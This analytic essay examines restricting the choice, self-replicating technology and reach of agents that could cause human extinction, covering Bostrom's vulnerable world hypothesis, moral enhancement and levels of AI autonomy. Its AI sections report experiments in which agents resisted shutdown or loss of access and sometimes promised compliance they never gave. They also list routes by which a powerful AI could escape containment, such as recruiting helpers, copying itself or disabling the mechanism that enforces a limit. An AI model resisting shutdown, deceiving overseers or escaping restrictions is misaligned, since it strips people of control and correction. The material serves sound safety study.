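# Restricting powerful agents to prevent extinction: limits on choice, on self-replicating technology and on reach into the world

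## Powerful agents, extinction and the case for restricting them

Some people, states or artificial intelligence (AI) systems may become able to kill every human being. One response is to restrict these agents beforehand by taking away their freedom to choose their own actions, their self-replicating technology, or their ability to affect the outside world. The idea belongs to the study of existential risk, which *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) traces to a 1996 book by the philosopher John Leslie. Much of the recent work on such restrictions comes from AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm.

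An agent here is anything that selects actions in pursuit of a goal: a person, an organisation, a state or an AI system. A powerful agent is one that could cause human extinction, alone or with its copies, if nothing stopped it. Extinction means the death of all human beings. This is narrower than "existential risk", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), also applies to events that would leave people alive but permanently and drastically limit what they could become.

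The narrow meaning is hard to satisfy. Analysts writing in Scientific American point out that a pathogen with a 99.99 per cent death rate would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. They also expect some people to survive a nuclear war, but they think someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that came close to killing everyone.

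A restriction on choice limits which goals or actions an agent can select. A drug that left a person unable to form a violent intention would be one, and so would building an AI system that predicts and explains but pursues no goals of its own. A restriction on technology limits the tools an agent may have, especially tools that copy themselves. A state might forbid private individuals to own DNA synthesis machines, or an AI company might prevent its model from starting new copies of itself. A restriction on reach limits the channels through which an agent can affect the world. Examples include confining a person to a prison cell and running an AI system on a computer with no network connection.

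Criminal law leaves an option open but attaches a penalty to it, so strictly speaking it is none of these restrictions. Because it relies on the penalty, it works only on agents that mind being penalized.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument that penalties might not be enough comes from Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and a ball can't be put back once it has been drawn.

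To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines a different history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. A government could close the physics departments, but the expelled students would try to guess the reason, and some would get it right. Scientists abroad would discover the method independently. Confiscating glass and batteries might become politically possible after a few cities had been destroyed, but too much of both would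 remain. No single person could destroy civilisation this way, but a few hundred people could if each destroyed a city, whether out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity.

The hypothesis itself is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

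- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance, and so no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- Actors have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

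"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This is far short of extinction, so the hypothesis could be true even if nobody could ever kill everyone. Bostrom argues only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and treats the two as ends of a range. Nielsen also explains why ordinary experience is a poor guide to such questions. On a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium, fire would be unknown and would sound absurd until someone understood enough chemistry to burn the whole surface.

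Bostrom lists four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change the spread of human motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, and build effective global governance. The first is much broader than a ban on self-replicating technology. Bostrom rejects a general halt to development, because inventive activity would have to stop almost everywhere, and favours slowing particular dangerous lines of work. Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that Bostrom's image of invention as drawing balls from an urn makes selective restriction look harder than it is. Technologies grow out of neighbouring technologies, so researchers could map them and locate many of the dangerous ones before anybody builds them. Bostrom partly accepts this, allowing that the balls may have textures that hint at their colour, which represents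 how dangerous a technology is.

Changing an agent's motives is similar to restricting its choices, but a restriction can remove an option without changing what the agent wants. Bostrom expects little from changing motives. Nobody knows, even to within several orders of magnitude, how many destructive people it would take to bring civilisation down with some future technology. Halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation if they could, shrinks it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude. That lowers the risk by 10 per cent if the uncertainty is spread evenly over three orders of magnitude and by 5 per cent if it is spread over six, which matches the range Bostrom gives.

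The other two options, preventive policing and global governance, concern who enforces a limit, not what the limit removes. The list has no separate entry for restricting an agent's reach. The closest measures are intercepting an attack already under way and controlling materials and instruments, which Bostrom treats as a partial measure. This is probably because the paper deals mostly with people and states, who already live in the world they might destroy. Keeping an agent out of the world from the start is an option mainly for agents that somebody builds.

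### The argument and its premises

In its barest form, the case for the three restrictions has four premises.

1. Deliberate extinction needs an agent that chooses it, means that scale to everyone, and a route from the agent into the world.
2. Removing any one of these is enough to prevent it.
3. Somebody can remove at least one of them reliably.
4. The cost of doing so is less than the risk it avoids.

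Parts of this are already in the literature. Torres holds that a catastrophe of this kind requires an "agent-tool coupling", because a tool destroys nothing unless an agent uses it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes three "pillars of agency": goal-directedness, intelligence and affordances (the actions open to a system). It claims that an AI system must have all three to pose the dangers the paper describes, and therefore looks mainly at limiting affordances and eliminating goal-directedness. The first corresponds to restricting reach and the second to restricting choice, but self-replication is not one of the pillars.

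The first premise depends on the word "deliberate". Torres imagines a world full of doomsday buttons and asks who would press one. Only someone who did not care about surviving and also wanted everyone else dead would do so, which rules out nearly all states and political terrorists. But Torres also thinks that far more agents could cause extinction by accident than would do it on purpose. One large-scale accident was the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954. American scientists calculated that it would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. A restriction on choice does not prevent a mistake like that, because nobody chose the outcome. Restrictions on technology and reach work better against accidents, since a sealed laboratory can contain a leak whether or not anyone intended it.

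A powerful agent could cause human extinction without self-replicating means such as germs or nanoscale robots. Self-replication gets around the problem of scale because things that replicate can spread worldwide at low cost and without heavy industry, as the physician John Sotos (2017) observes in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. But there are slower routes. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, point out that humans can live only in a narrow range of conditions, with breathable air, liquid water, moderate temperatures and pressures, and complex food. Machines already work outside those conditions, on the sea floor and on Mars. A large enough industrial expansion by machines could push one of those conditions beyond what humans can survive.

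The harm may also come from many agents together. In Bostrom's example, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, and billions of people ruin civilisation through small acts, each done for a good ordinary reason. Critch and Krueger raise the same possibility for AI systems that interact with one another and with people. No participant chooses extinction or has the means to cause it. Restricting any one of them achieves almost nothing, and the premise does not describe these cases.

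If all three conditions are necessary, the absence of one is sufficient for safety, as the second premise says, but only if the conditions are counted across everyone involved. An AI system with no route into the world may persuade a person who has one, and a person without a pathogen may buy it from someone who would never release it. A restriction therefore has to prevent any group of agents from combining all three conditions, which is much harder than removing one condition from a single agent.

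How much would be lost through restriction depends almost entirely on which restriction is chosen. Bostrom reckons that a complete end to invention would itself be an existential catastrophe, because it would condemn humanity to permanent stagnation, so at that extreme the fourth premise is false. In favour of restriction, Bostrom's 2002 paper stresses that humanity cannot learn about extinction by trial and error, and that the loss includes future generations. The premise may also be true for humanity but false for everyone in a position to act on it. Bostrom supposes that the Manhattan Project's physicists had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. Humanity would have been better off waiting, but the project's leaders might well have gone ahead because they feared a German bomb.

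### How reliable a restriction must be

The word "reliably" in the third premise sets a demanding standard when many agents can cause extinction. Suppose there are N such agents, acting independently, and each has a probability p of causing extinction in any year. The chance that all of them refrain for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a million agents and a probability of one in a million each, the yearly risk is about 63 per cent. The hazard rate, or expected number of catastrophes per year, is roughly N times p, which is one in this case.

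If a restriction removes 99 per cent of the hazard, the yearly risk falls to about 1 per cent. Over a century, the risk still adds up to 63 per cent, because a hundred years at a hundredth of the hazard is the same exposure as one year at the full hazard. In this model, which is Sotos's, the median survival time is about 0.7 divided by the product of N and p.

| Share of hazard removed | Risk in one year | Risk over a century | Median survival |
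|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | almost 100% | 8 months |
| 90% | 9.5% | more than 99.9% | 7 years |
| 99% | 1.0% | 63% | 69 years |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 690 years |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 6,900 years |

To get a less arbitrary N, Sotos searched a database of biomedical papers and found about 180,000 people who had written at least five articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies the formula to that number. If each person has a one-in-a-million chance of acting in a given year, civilisation's median lifespan is 3.8 years. If an attack also required so much capital that only 2,755 entities could mount one, the median would rise to 251 years. But if just one of those entities had a 15 per cent chance of acting each year, the median would fall to 4.2 years. A restriction that works on nearly everyone can therefore lose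 almost all its benefit if it misses one determined agent.

Sotos explicitly assumes that the agents act independently, that N and p stay constant, that the technology never fails, and that the first use ends everything. Probably none of these assumptions is exactly right. Better defences would lower N, for instance. Nobody has measured p either, and the figure of one in a million is an illustration. Sotos counts accidents in p, so the calculation covers more than the deliberate acts in the first premise. It can also include AI systems, though independence is a doubtful assumption there because a dangerous flaw in one model would be present in all its copies. The table does establish how the results scale. When many agents hold the capability for a long time, a restriction that stops 99 attempts in 100 delays catastrophe by decades.

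### Why AI systems came to count as powerful agents

A tool that does only what its user tells it is a weak candidate for restriction. AI systems became candidates because of an argument about goals. An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off, so a capable AI system might seek resources and avoid shutdown without valuing either for its own sake. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. It also explains how an AI system could be dangerous without meeting Torres's test for pressing the button. The system may outlive humanity, so it need not be suicidal, and it could harm people merely because they are in its way, without hating them.

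Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in 2021. In their model an agent moves between states, each carrying a reward. The power of a state s is the value the agent can expect from the best course open to it afterwards, averaged over uncertainty about the rewards:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward at s, V\* is the value of the best policy starting there, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Shutdown leads only back to itself, so it offers fewer options than any room that leads to several places. Turner and colleagues proved that when one state's options include a relabelled copy of another's, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the first state as favour the second. Shutdown is therefore not the best move for most shuffles.

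David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the theorem but denies that it supports the fear of extinction. An agent acts on the rewards it has, not on permutations of them. Thorstad also proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting, most agents would now prefer to spend eternity there. Either adding harmless states is an easy solution to the problem, or counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. The deeper objection is that showing power is useful to an agent doesn't show that the agent would pursue it however much it harmed everyone else, which the argument for extinction requires. Money helps with most people's goals, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too.

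This is a good objection to the claim that AI agents in general would seek catastrophic power. It has less force against restricting them because, by the arithmetic above, even a rare disposition to seek such power is enough for catastrophe when many systems have the capability. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the convergence claim but doubts that it predicts much, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing its final goals. Tarsney finds that it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which are the agents at issue here.

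There is now some behavioural evidence too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concluded in June that the empirical argument for catastrophic resistance to shutdown needed substantially more evidence. In November Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, reported on 15 models in 142 simulated workplace scenarios, each of which gave an AI agent a decision about itself. In one, an agent learns that stopping for a security update means it will be deleted. The agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the unwelcome outcome in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 episodes, and in 70 per cent of those cases the outcome that the agent's principal needed never happened. The rate of such actions ranged from 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

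Of the nine kinds of decision that Zhang and colleagues tested, giving up access or computing power drew the most resistance, at 69 per cent, while accepting shutdown came near the middle. When agents resisted, they cited their own fate in 37 per cent of cases, the task in 30 per cent and other people in 19 per cent, which fits the theory that goals produce this behaviour without a survival instinct. These rates do not describe everyday use, because each of the 46 base scenarios puts the agent under all eight of the pressures studied at once. Resisting the loss of a permission is also very different from seeking anyone's death. The experiment supports the modest claim that some current systems resist limits, often without saying so. In 35 per cent of the cases of resistance, the agent promised to comply but never did.

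Critch and Krueger try to avoid assumptions about motives. They call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and no group of people could then stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. They suggest that any one of three capabilities might be enough. A system might out-research all the world's scientists and engineers combined. It might replicate and consume resources faster than people could intervene, much as a virus can kill a far more intelligent animal. Or it might be persuasive enough to make nations hand over control. None of these requires general superintelligence, and the "system" may be many programs that nobody designed to work together.

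A prepotent system need not be fatal, but Critch and Krueger expect that an arbitrary one would be, for the same reason that an arbitrary planet would be uninhabitable. Under the definition, a system can become prepotent after it is deployed, after which people can perhaps steer the change it causes but cannot stop it. Any restriction therefore has to be in place and working before that point.

### Whether restrictions can hold at all

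It may be that no restriction would hold against an agent of that kind. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, set out an argument whose last step is that limits on a sufficiently powerful agent's actions will fail by default. They illustrate it with a robot that gives valuable advice and is known to seek power. Its owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot has four kinds of way out:

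- It can act through others, for example by promising a human helper a share of its future power.
- It can make tools or copies, by building a second robot to which the order does not apply or by uploading its code to a nearby computer.
- It can attack the restriction, by damaging the cameras with which it sees the circle, or by rubbing out the chalk.
- It can do something that nobody foresaw, such as discovering a way to manipulate human minds that no one knew existed.

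The last of these is the hardest to answer, because designers can block only the routes they think of. The others work directly against the three restrictions. An agent can defeat a limit on reach by persuading a helper and a limit on technology by making copies, and any mechanism that enforces a limit is a physical object in the same world as the agent.

Kovarik and colleagues assume an agent capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation and take no position on whether anyone could build one. They do not estimate how much power an agent would need to break a given restriction, which someone designing a restriction would most want to know. Far fewer agents could escape a sealed room with no network connection than could step out of a chalk circle. Kovarik and colleagues also assume that, because people cannot specify their values perfectly, the agent will have a goal that gives it a reason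 to get out. Their argument therefore does not apply to restricting choice by building a system with no goals, provided that nobody later turns the system into an agent.

The argument is weak when applied to humans, because no person is an arbitrarily powerful optimiser and most prisoners do not escape. Humans are hard to restrict because there are so many of them, and any limit strict enough to stop the one dangerous person in a million would also restrict everyone else.

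## Limiting the free choice of human beings

A limit on everybody's choices would be easier to accept if people came to want what it required, or never noticed it. Philosophers have explored both possibilities in a debate about moral enhancement, which means making people morally better, especially with drugs, genetic changes or brain stimulation. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu connected this debate to extinction in a 2008 paper and in the book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They think humanity may destroy itself with its technology unless people improve morally, and that if anyone develops safe and effective means of moral enhancement, everyone should have to use them.

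### Why harming is easier than helping

Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, start from a mismatch between people's moral feelings and the power of modern technology. For most of human existence, people lived in small groups with tools that affected only their immediate surroundings, and their moral feelings evolved to suit that life. A few states gained the power to destroy the world in the middle of the twentieth century. Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of people will gain it this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. Even if very few want to use it, a population of billions is bound to include some who do.

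Persson and Savulescu argue that the gap matters because it is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good. Anyone with a car could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd. To save as many, the driver would have to come across people who were already in danger and be able to remove that danger, which hardly ever happens. A life also depends on countless conditions, and removing any one of them ends it, so securing a single condition does not guarantee that the life continues. They call the extreme case "Ultimate Harm", an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Nobody can do an equal amount of good, because saving the world from one threat does not protect it from later ones.

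In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the bioethicist John Harris (2010) calls the claim about harm absurd. He cites Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people aboard, and so probably saved nine times as many people as a gunman had killed at Virginia Tech two years earlier. He also cites vaccination, which wiped out smallpox. Persson and Savulescu answer that opportunities like Schuringa's are very rare, and that the smallpox campaign took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas a deliberate release could spread the disease much faster.

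Persson and Savulescu are right about how often the opportunities arise, but the house of cards describes a person better than a species. A person dies when a single vital condition fails. Humanity has billions of members in very different places, so killing most of them would not cause extinction. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that attack will outpace defence on a global scale. Harris bets on defence, and wants to use cognitive enhancement (making people cleverer) to speed up the science that produces vaccines. Persson and Savulescu think we can pursue both cognitive and moral enhancement, and would like some of that faster science to go into the latter.

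### Walker's argument against relinquishment

"Ship of Fools", an essay by the philosopher Mark Walker, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing three options. According to The New Atlantis's summary, the first option, carrying on as usual, is itself the problem, because more and more people will be able to do greater and greater harm, particularly with biotechnology. The second, relinquishment, means deliberately giving up dangerous knowledge and tools, which would take draconian measures that hardly seem plausible. The third is transhumanism. In a passage that appears in First Things' *Saving Humanity One Chip at a Time* (2009), Walker defines this as the thesis that people can and ought to use technology to improve human biology, making themselves smarter, happier, longer-lived and more virtuous, until they become a new kind of being.

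According to The New Atlantis, Walker accepts the risk because posthumans could probably do little more evil than ordinary people already can or soon will be able to. Once ordinary people can kill everyone, nobody can do anything much worse, so giving posthumans more power adds little danger, and making them more virtuous is a gain.

This compares only the worst that each kind of being could do. Their chance of succeeding also matters, and a cleverer murderer would make fewer mistakes. Ordinary humans would also still exist during the transition, with whatever weapons they already had. Removing the danger they pose would require nearly all of them to accept enhancement, which might take measures as draconian as those that make relinquishment look implausible.

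### Removing the option, the motive or the will

A restriction on human choice can remove the option, the motive or the will. Prison removes the option. A prisoner may still want and decide to attack someone outside, but cannot do it. A drug that made someone less aggressive would weaken the motive but leave the act available. Persson and Savulescu give the example of hormonal castration, which lowers a paedophile's sex drive and with it the risk of an offence. Removing the will leaves a person with the means and perhaps the desire, but unable to form the intention or keep it long enough to act.

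Moral enhancement works on motives. To find out what would be wrong with working on the will, Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, imagine a computer in the year 2050. Scientists have modified human genes so that every neuron signals when it fires and outside light can control it. A worldwide network carries the signals to the God Machine, which works like this:

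1. It monitors the thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions of every human being.
2. It ignores small wrongs, such as minor lies and infidelities. Only acts that would have put someone in prison count, and the prisons have closed.
3. When someone forms an intention to commit murder and is certain to carry it out, the machine changes the intention within nanoseconds.
4. The would-be murderer feels an ordinary change of mind, a revulsion at killing an innocent person, and puts it down to a good moral education.

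People know that the machine exists, but not how often it intervenes. Some value complete freedom so much that they take extra moral training to rid themselves of the evil intentions that would trigger an intervention.

Savulescu and Persson think the machine would preserve most freedom because it would not interfere with people who choose permissible acts. The law already forbids murder, and having one's mind changed before committing it seems better than serving a life sentence afterward. A person might even join voluntarily, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and live. Criminals probably wouldn't volunteer, so the authorities would have to connect some people by force. Savulescu and Persson concede that this would undermine autonomy, but they think preventing harm justifies it. They do not class the machine as moral enhancement, since it would not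 improve anyone's motives, and they do not expect anyone to build it soon, if ever.

A God Machine that only had to prevent extinction could have a far higher threshold for intervening. It would leave ordinary murderers alone and might go decades without acting, but it would still have to read everyone's mind.

### Whether someone who would have been stopped acts freely

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt devised a kind of case that tests the principle of alternate possibilities, the view that people are free and responsible only when they could have done something else. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) uses a version in which a person weighs the reasons and decides to do the right thing. Unknown to this person, a mechanism in their brain would have forced the same decision if they had been about to make a wrong one. The mechanism stays idle. The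 person could not have decided otherwise, yet seems to deserve as much praise as anyone else who made the decision for those reasons. If so, the principle is mistaken.

Harris compares this to sitting in a room without knowing that the door is locked. You are not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree, but say that you stay freely if you want to stay. If you don't know whether the door is locked, and don't check because you are happy where you are, it would be odd if the lock determined whether you were staying freely. Harris also argues that anyone who gives up the principle must give up the idea that "ought" implies "can". Persson and Savulescu reply that you can have a duty to stay even when staying is the only thing you can do, because the idea rules out duties you are unable to perform, and you are able to stay.

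The test shows that the God Machine does not make everyone unfree, at least if freedom depends only on what actually leads to a decision. It does not show that a person remains free when the machine alters their mind, and that is the person the restriction is aimed at. The test also assumes that the mechanism is secret. The locked door does not affect your deliberation because you do not know about it, but everyone in the story knows about the God Machine, and a person might refrain from murder simply because there is no point in trying.

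Another difficulty is that an intervention by the machine feels exactly like a change of heart. A person may well be acting freely, but neither they nor anyone else can tell. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* raises the related problem that people seem unable to give themselves or others warranted praise for holding back from a grossly immoral act.

### The freedom to fall

Harris's best-known objection to moral enhancement draws on John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks goodness has to be a choice, and that "There is no virtue in doing what you must". He argues that moral enhancement threatens to make wrongdoing impossible, whereas a society should leave people free to do wrong but give them moral, legal and prudential reasons not to.

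Persson and Savulescu reply that moral enhancement would leave people free whether or not freedom is compatible with prior causes determining everything they do. If it is compatible, enhancement would cause people to do good more often, as a virtuous person's character already does, and nobody thinks virtuous people are unfree. If freedom instead requires some choices to escape prior causes, enhancement could never be fully effective, because people's freedom would limit what it could do to them. Tom Douglas adds in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* that having the capacity to be moral is no reason to refuse help in using it, because temptation often gets in the way.

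The dilemma treats freedom as a matter of causes and alternatives, but Robert Sparrow argues in *Better Living Through Chemistry* (2013) that it is also a relation between people. A slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still a slave, because the master could interfere at any time. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this domination, and Sparrow concludes that the God Machine dominates everyone even while it does nothing. The point also applies to compulsory drugs. A teacher who shapes a child's character has to be ready to justify the lesson, and the child may one day reply with a better argument, whereas a drug gives the person taking it no chance to argue back.

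Persson and Savulescu consider any comparison with slavery an exaggeration, since the machine removes a few terrible options and leaves the rest of life alone. But a kind master also leaves a slave's life alone, and the slave still lacks a citizen's partial control over whoever holds power. Whether Sparrow's objection holds therefore depends on the arrangements for controlling the machine.

Harris also thinks that the ability to do wrong is valuable because people learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, such as petty theft and tax evasion. They quote Ivan Karamazov, who asks in Dostoevsky's novel why anyone should come to know good and evil if that requires the torture of a child. Their argument is stronger for extinction, which would leave nobody to learn from it.

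Ethicists disagree about how much freedom is worth. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the arguments, contrasts David DeGrazia's warning not to exaggerate the value of freedom with Bronstein's doubt that moral perfection is worth a large-scale loss of autonomy. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, observes that critics have to explain why moral behaviour is not valuable enough to outweigh the freedom to fall. Harris calls freedom "certainly as precious, perhaps more precious than life". A person can reasonably put freedom above their own life, but it is much harder to justify that choice for the whole species, since extinction would also end the lives and the freedom of everyone who would have chosen differently.

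### Error and capture

Harris asked how anyone could regulate, challenge or review the God Machine. In the original story, the machine itself decides which acts to prevent. Persson and Savulescu later proposed that an elected assembly review it regularly and decide borderline cases. Some acts, such as killing innocent people, would be on a permanent blacklist, and others on a permanent list of allowed acts. If assembly members were about to take an act off either list, the machine would interfere with their decision. Persson and Savulescu defend this limit on democracy by pointing to Hitler's rise to power in 1933. The limit would protect the lists from a bad assembly, but it would also stop the assembly from correcting a list that was wrong from the start.

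Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, worries that a thinking machine could reason its way into monstrous interventions. Persson and Savulescu respond to the risk of malfunction by arguing that billions of people are comfortable with a God who permits atrocities, and that the machine might be more reliable. This reply gives no reason to trust the machine. A device that can rewrite every mind on Earth in nanoseconds could cause human extinction if it failed or if somebody stole it, so it is itself a powerful agent.

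Capture is the more likely danger with ordinary drugs. Sparrow thinks it would be much easier to make people docile than to make them act for the right reasons, and that an authoritarian government would want them docile. Sparrow also sees a "bootstrapping" problem. If people are too immoral to handle their existing technology, we have little reason to expect them to use moral enhancement well. Institutions good enough to be trusted with it may also be able to deal with the original dangers without it.

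### What the drugs can do, and what they might do to judgment

The experiments behind the proposal involve much lower stakes than the destruction of the world. In one that Savulescu and Persson discuss, Molly Crockett and colleagues depleted volunteers' tryptophan, which the body uses to make the brain chemical serotonin. The volunteers then played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Volunteers with depleted tryptophan rejected more of the unfair offers. This suggests that common antidepressants, which act on serotonin, could make people easier to exploit. Savulescu and Persson admit that it is unclear whether the effect comes from a sense of fairness or from reluctance to harm the other player. They also cite a study in which identical twins behaved much more alike in this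 game than fraternal twins. This is evidence that genes influence the behaviour, but it doesn't show that anyone could safely change it.

*Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* concludes that universal moral improvement is unlikely and that stimulation would more probably change some moral decisions but not others. We can infer almost nothing about the rare person who wants to kill everyone from a shift in how volunteers divide small sums. For the proposal to work, treatment would have to change that person lastingly, probably without consent, and hardly ever fail. Persson and Savulescu themselves wrote in 2008 that biomedical treatment could change core moral dispositions only very slightly, and in 2011 that finding the techniques might well take too long.

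Treatment could also make people worse at judging what to do. Harris points out that strong aversions are part of morality, since a person who felt none towards a torturer would lack something important. Harris doubts that any drug could remove only the bad aversions, and thinks racial prejudice rests largely on false beliefs, which education can correct. Persson and Savulescu reply that they want to strengthen sympathy as a response to reasons for it, and that a drug that clouded a person's view of those reasons would not enhance sympathy. Their reply defines enhancement but doesn't identify a drug that fits the definition. Sparrow notes that ecstasy makes people feel compassion, but that this may make them behave worse when morality requires them to follow a principle or help distant strangers.

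A treatment that made everyone trusting could stop some people from causing a catastrophe, but it could also stop others from preventing one, since that may require suspicion or disobedience. It would also do nothing about carelessness, a risk Harris illustrates with the astronomer Martin Rees's remark that a global village will have its global village idiots. Persson and Savulescu accept that moral enhancement would not be enough on its own.

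### How few dangerous people can remain

Even a method that worked might not change enough people. Bostrom points out that with some technologies, one person who wants to destroy civilisation and has the means is enough, so reducing the number of such people achieves nothing until it reaches zero. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be beyond deterrence, which is more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion.

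Suppose that each of the 8,000 could kill everyone. If moral enhancement cures 99.9 per cent of them, eight remain. If it cures 99.99 per cent, the expected number left is 0.8, and there is still a 55 per cent chance that at least one remains. The cure rate must reach 99.999 per cent for that chance to fall to about 8 per cent. Every new generation would need the same treatment with the same success.

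These figures assume that dangerous people are as likely to be treated as anyone else, which would not be true of a voluntary programme. If 95 per cent of the world accepted a perfect treatment but half of the 8,000 dangerous people refused it, the programme would change billions of harmless people and still leave 4,000 dangerous ones. Compulsion would reach more of them, but somebody would have to find the people in hiding and treat the officials who ran the programme.

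The prospects are better when few people have the means. If only the roughly 180,000 researchers whom Sotos counted could use a dangerous technique, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to destroy civilisation, there would be about a 16 per cent chance that the group contained such a person. Screening that caught nine in ten such people would lower the chance that one remained to about 2 per cent. Bostrom sees some value in screening laboratory staff during the first years of a dangerous technology, before it becomes easy to use. Motives also matter more when the danger comes from a handful of states. If two nuclear rivals regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do, neither would have much reason to strike first.

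Bostrom is less hopeful about preventing harm that builds up from many small selfish acts. For example, an act might ruin civilisation if half the world did it, and half the world might be willing to do it for a gain of at least 1 per cent of their income. If people became altruistic enough to hold out for 2 per cent, that change would prevent ruin only if the gain lay between 1 and 2 per cent.

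## Building AI that does not choose its own goals or actions

The God Machine has to change people who already have plans of their own, whereas an AI developer can decide, before building a system, how much it will choose for itself. How much software chooses for itself depends on who sets the goal, who works out the plan and who approves each step, not on whether machines have free will. When a driver asks a navigation program for the fastest route, the program works out the plan, but the driver sets the goal and can ignore any turn.

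### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to work without its user. It names each of its five levels after the role left to the user, and illustrates them with an agent that researches the economic effects of generative AI. The table applies the same levels to booking a family holiday.

| Level | User's role | How the family books its holiday |
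|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user compares destinations and makes the bookings. The agent summarises reviews when asked. |
| 2 | Collaborator | They plan the trip together. The agent looks for flights while the user picks a hotel, and the user can take over the flights at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans the trip and asks whether the family prefers a beach or a city. The user can request changes but cannot take over. |
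| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything and comes back only for a password or for permission to pay. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent plans, books and pays. The user can read its log or switch it off. |

Engineers have used such scales for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these five levels to sort a company's agents by risk, and traces them to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines.

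Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that runs a calculator all day without supervision has a lot of autonomy but can do almost nothing. Developers can therefore choose an agent's level of autonomy. To hold developers to that choice, Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would give the body a working copy of the agent and evidence of how it behaves, and the body would run its own tests. The agent would need a new certificate if it were given a new tool or used in a new environment.

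A low level on this scale guarantees less than it seems to. The five levels differ in who plans and who approves, but the goal comes from the user's request at every level, so an agent that had picked up a hidden goal during training could be at any of them. The "user" can also be another AI system, in which case there may be no human choosing anything. Feng and colleagues also point out that an agent that can earn money after one click of approval is about as risky as one that needs no click.

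### Tool AI and bounded services

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used navigation software as a model for advanced AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). Karnofsky's "tool" calculates which action would best serve some purpose and displays that action, its likely effects and some alternatives. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. The tool could be just as intelligent as the agent, but a person would always decide whether to act on its answer.

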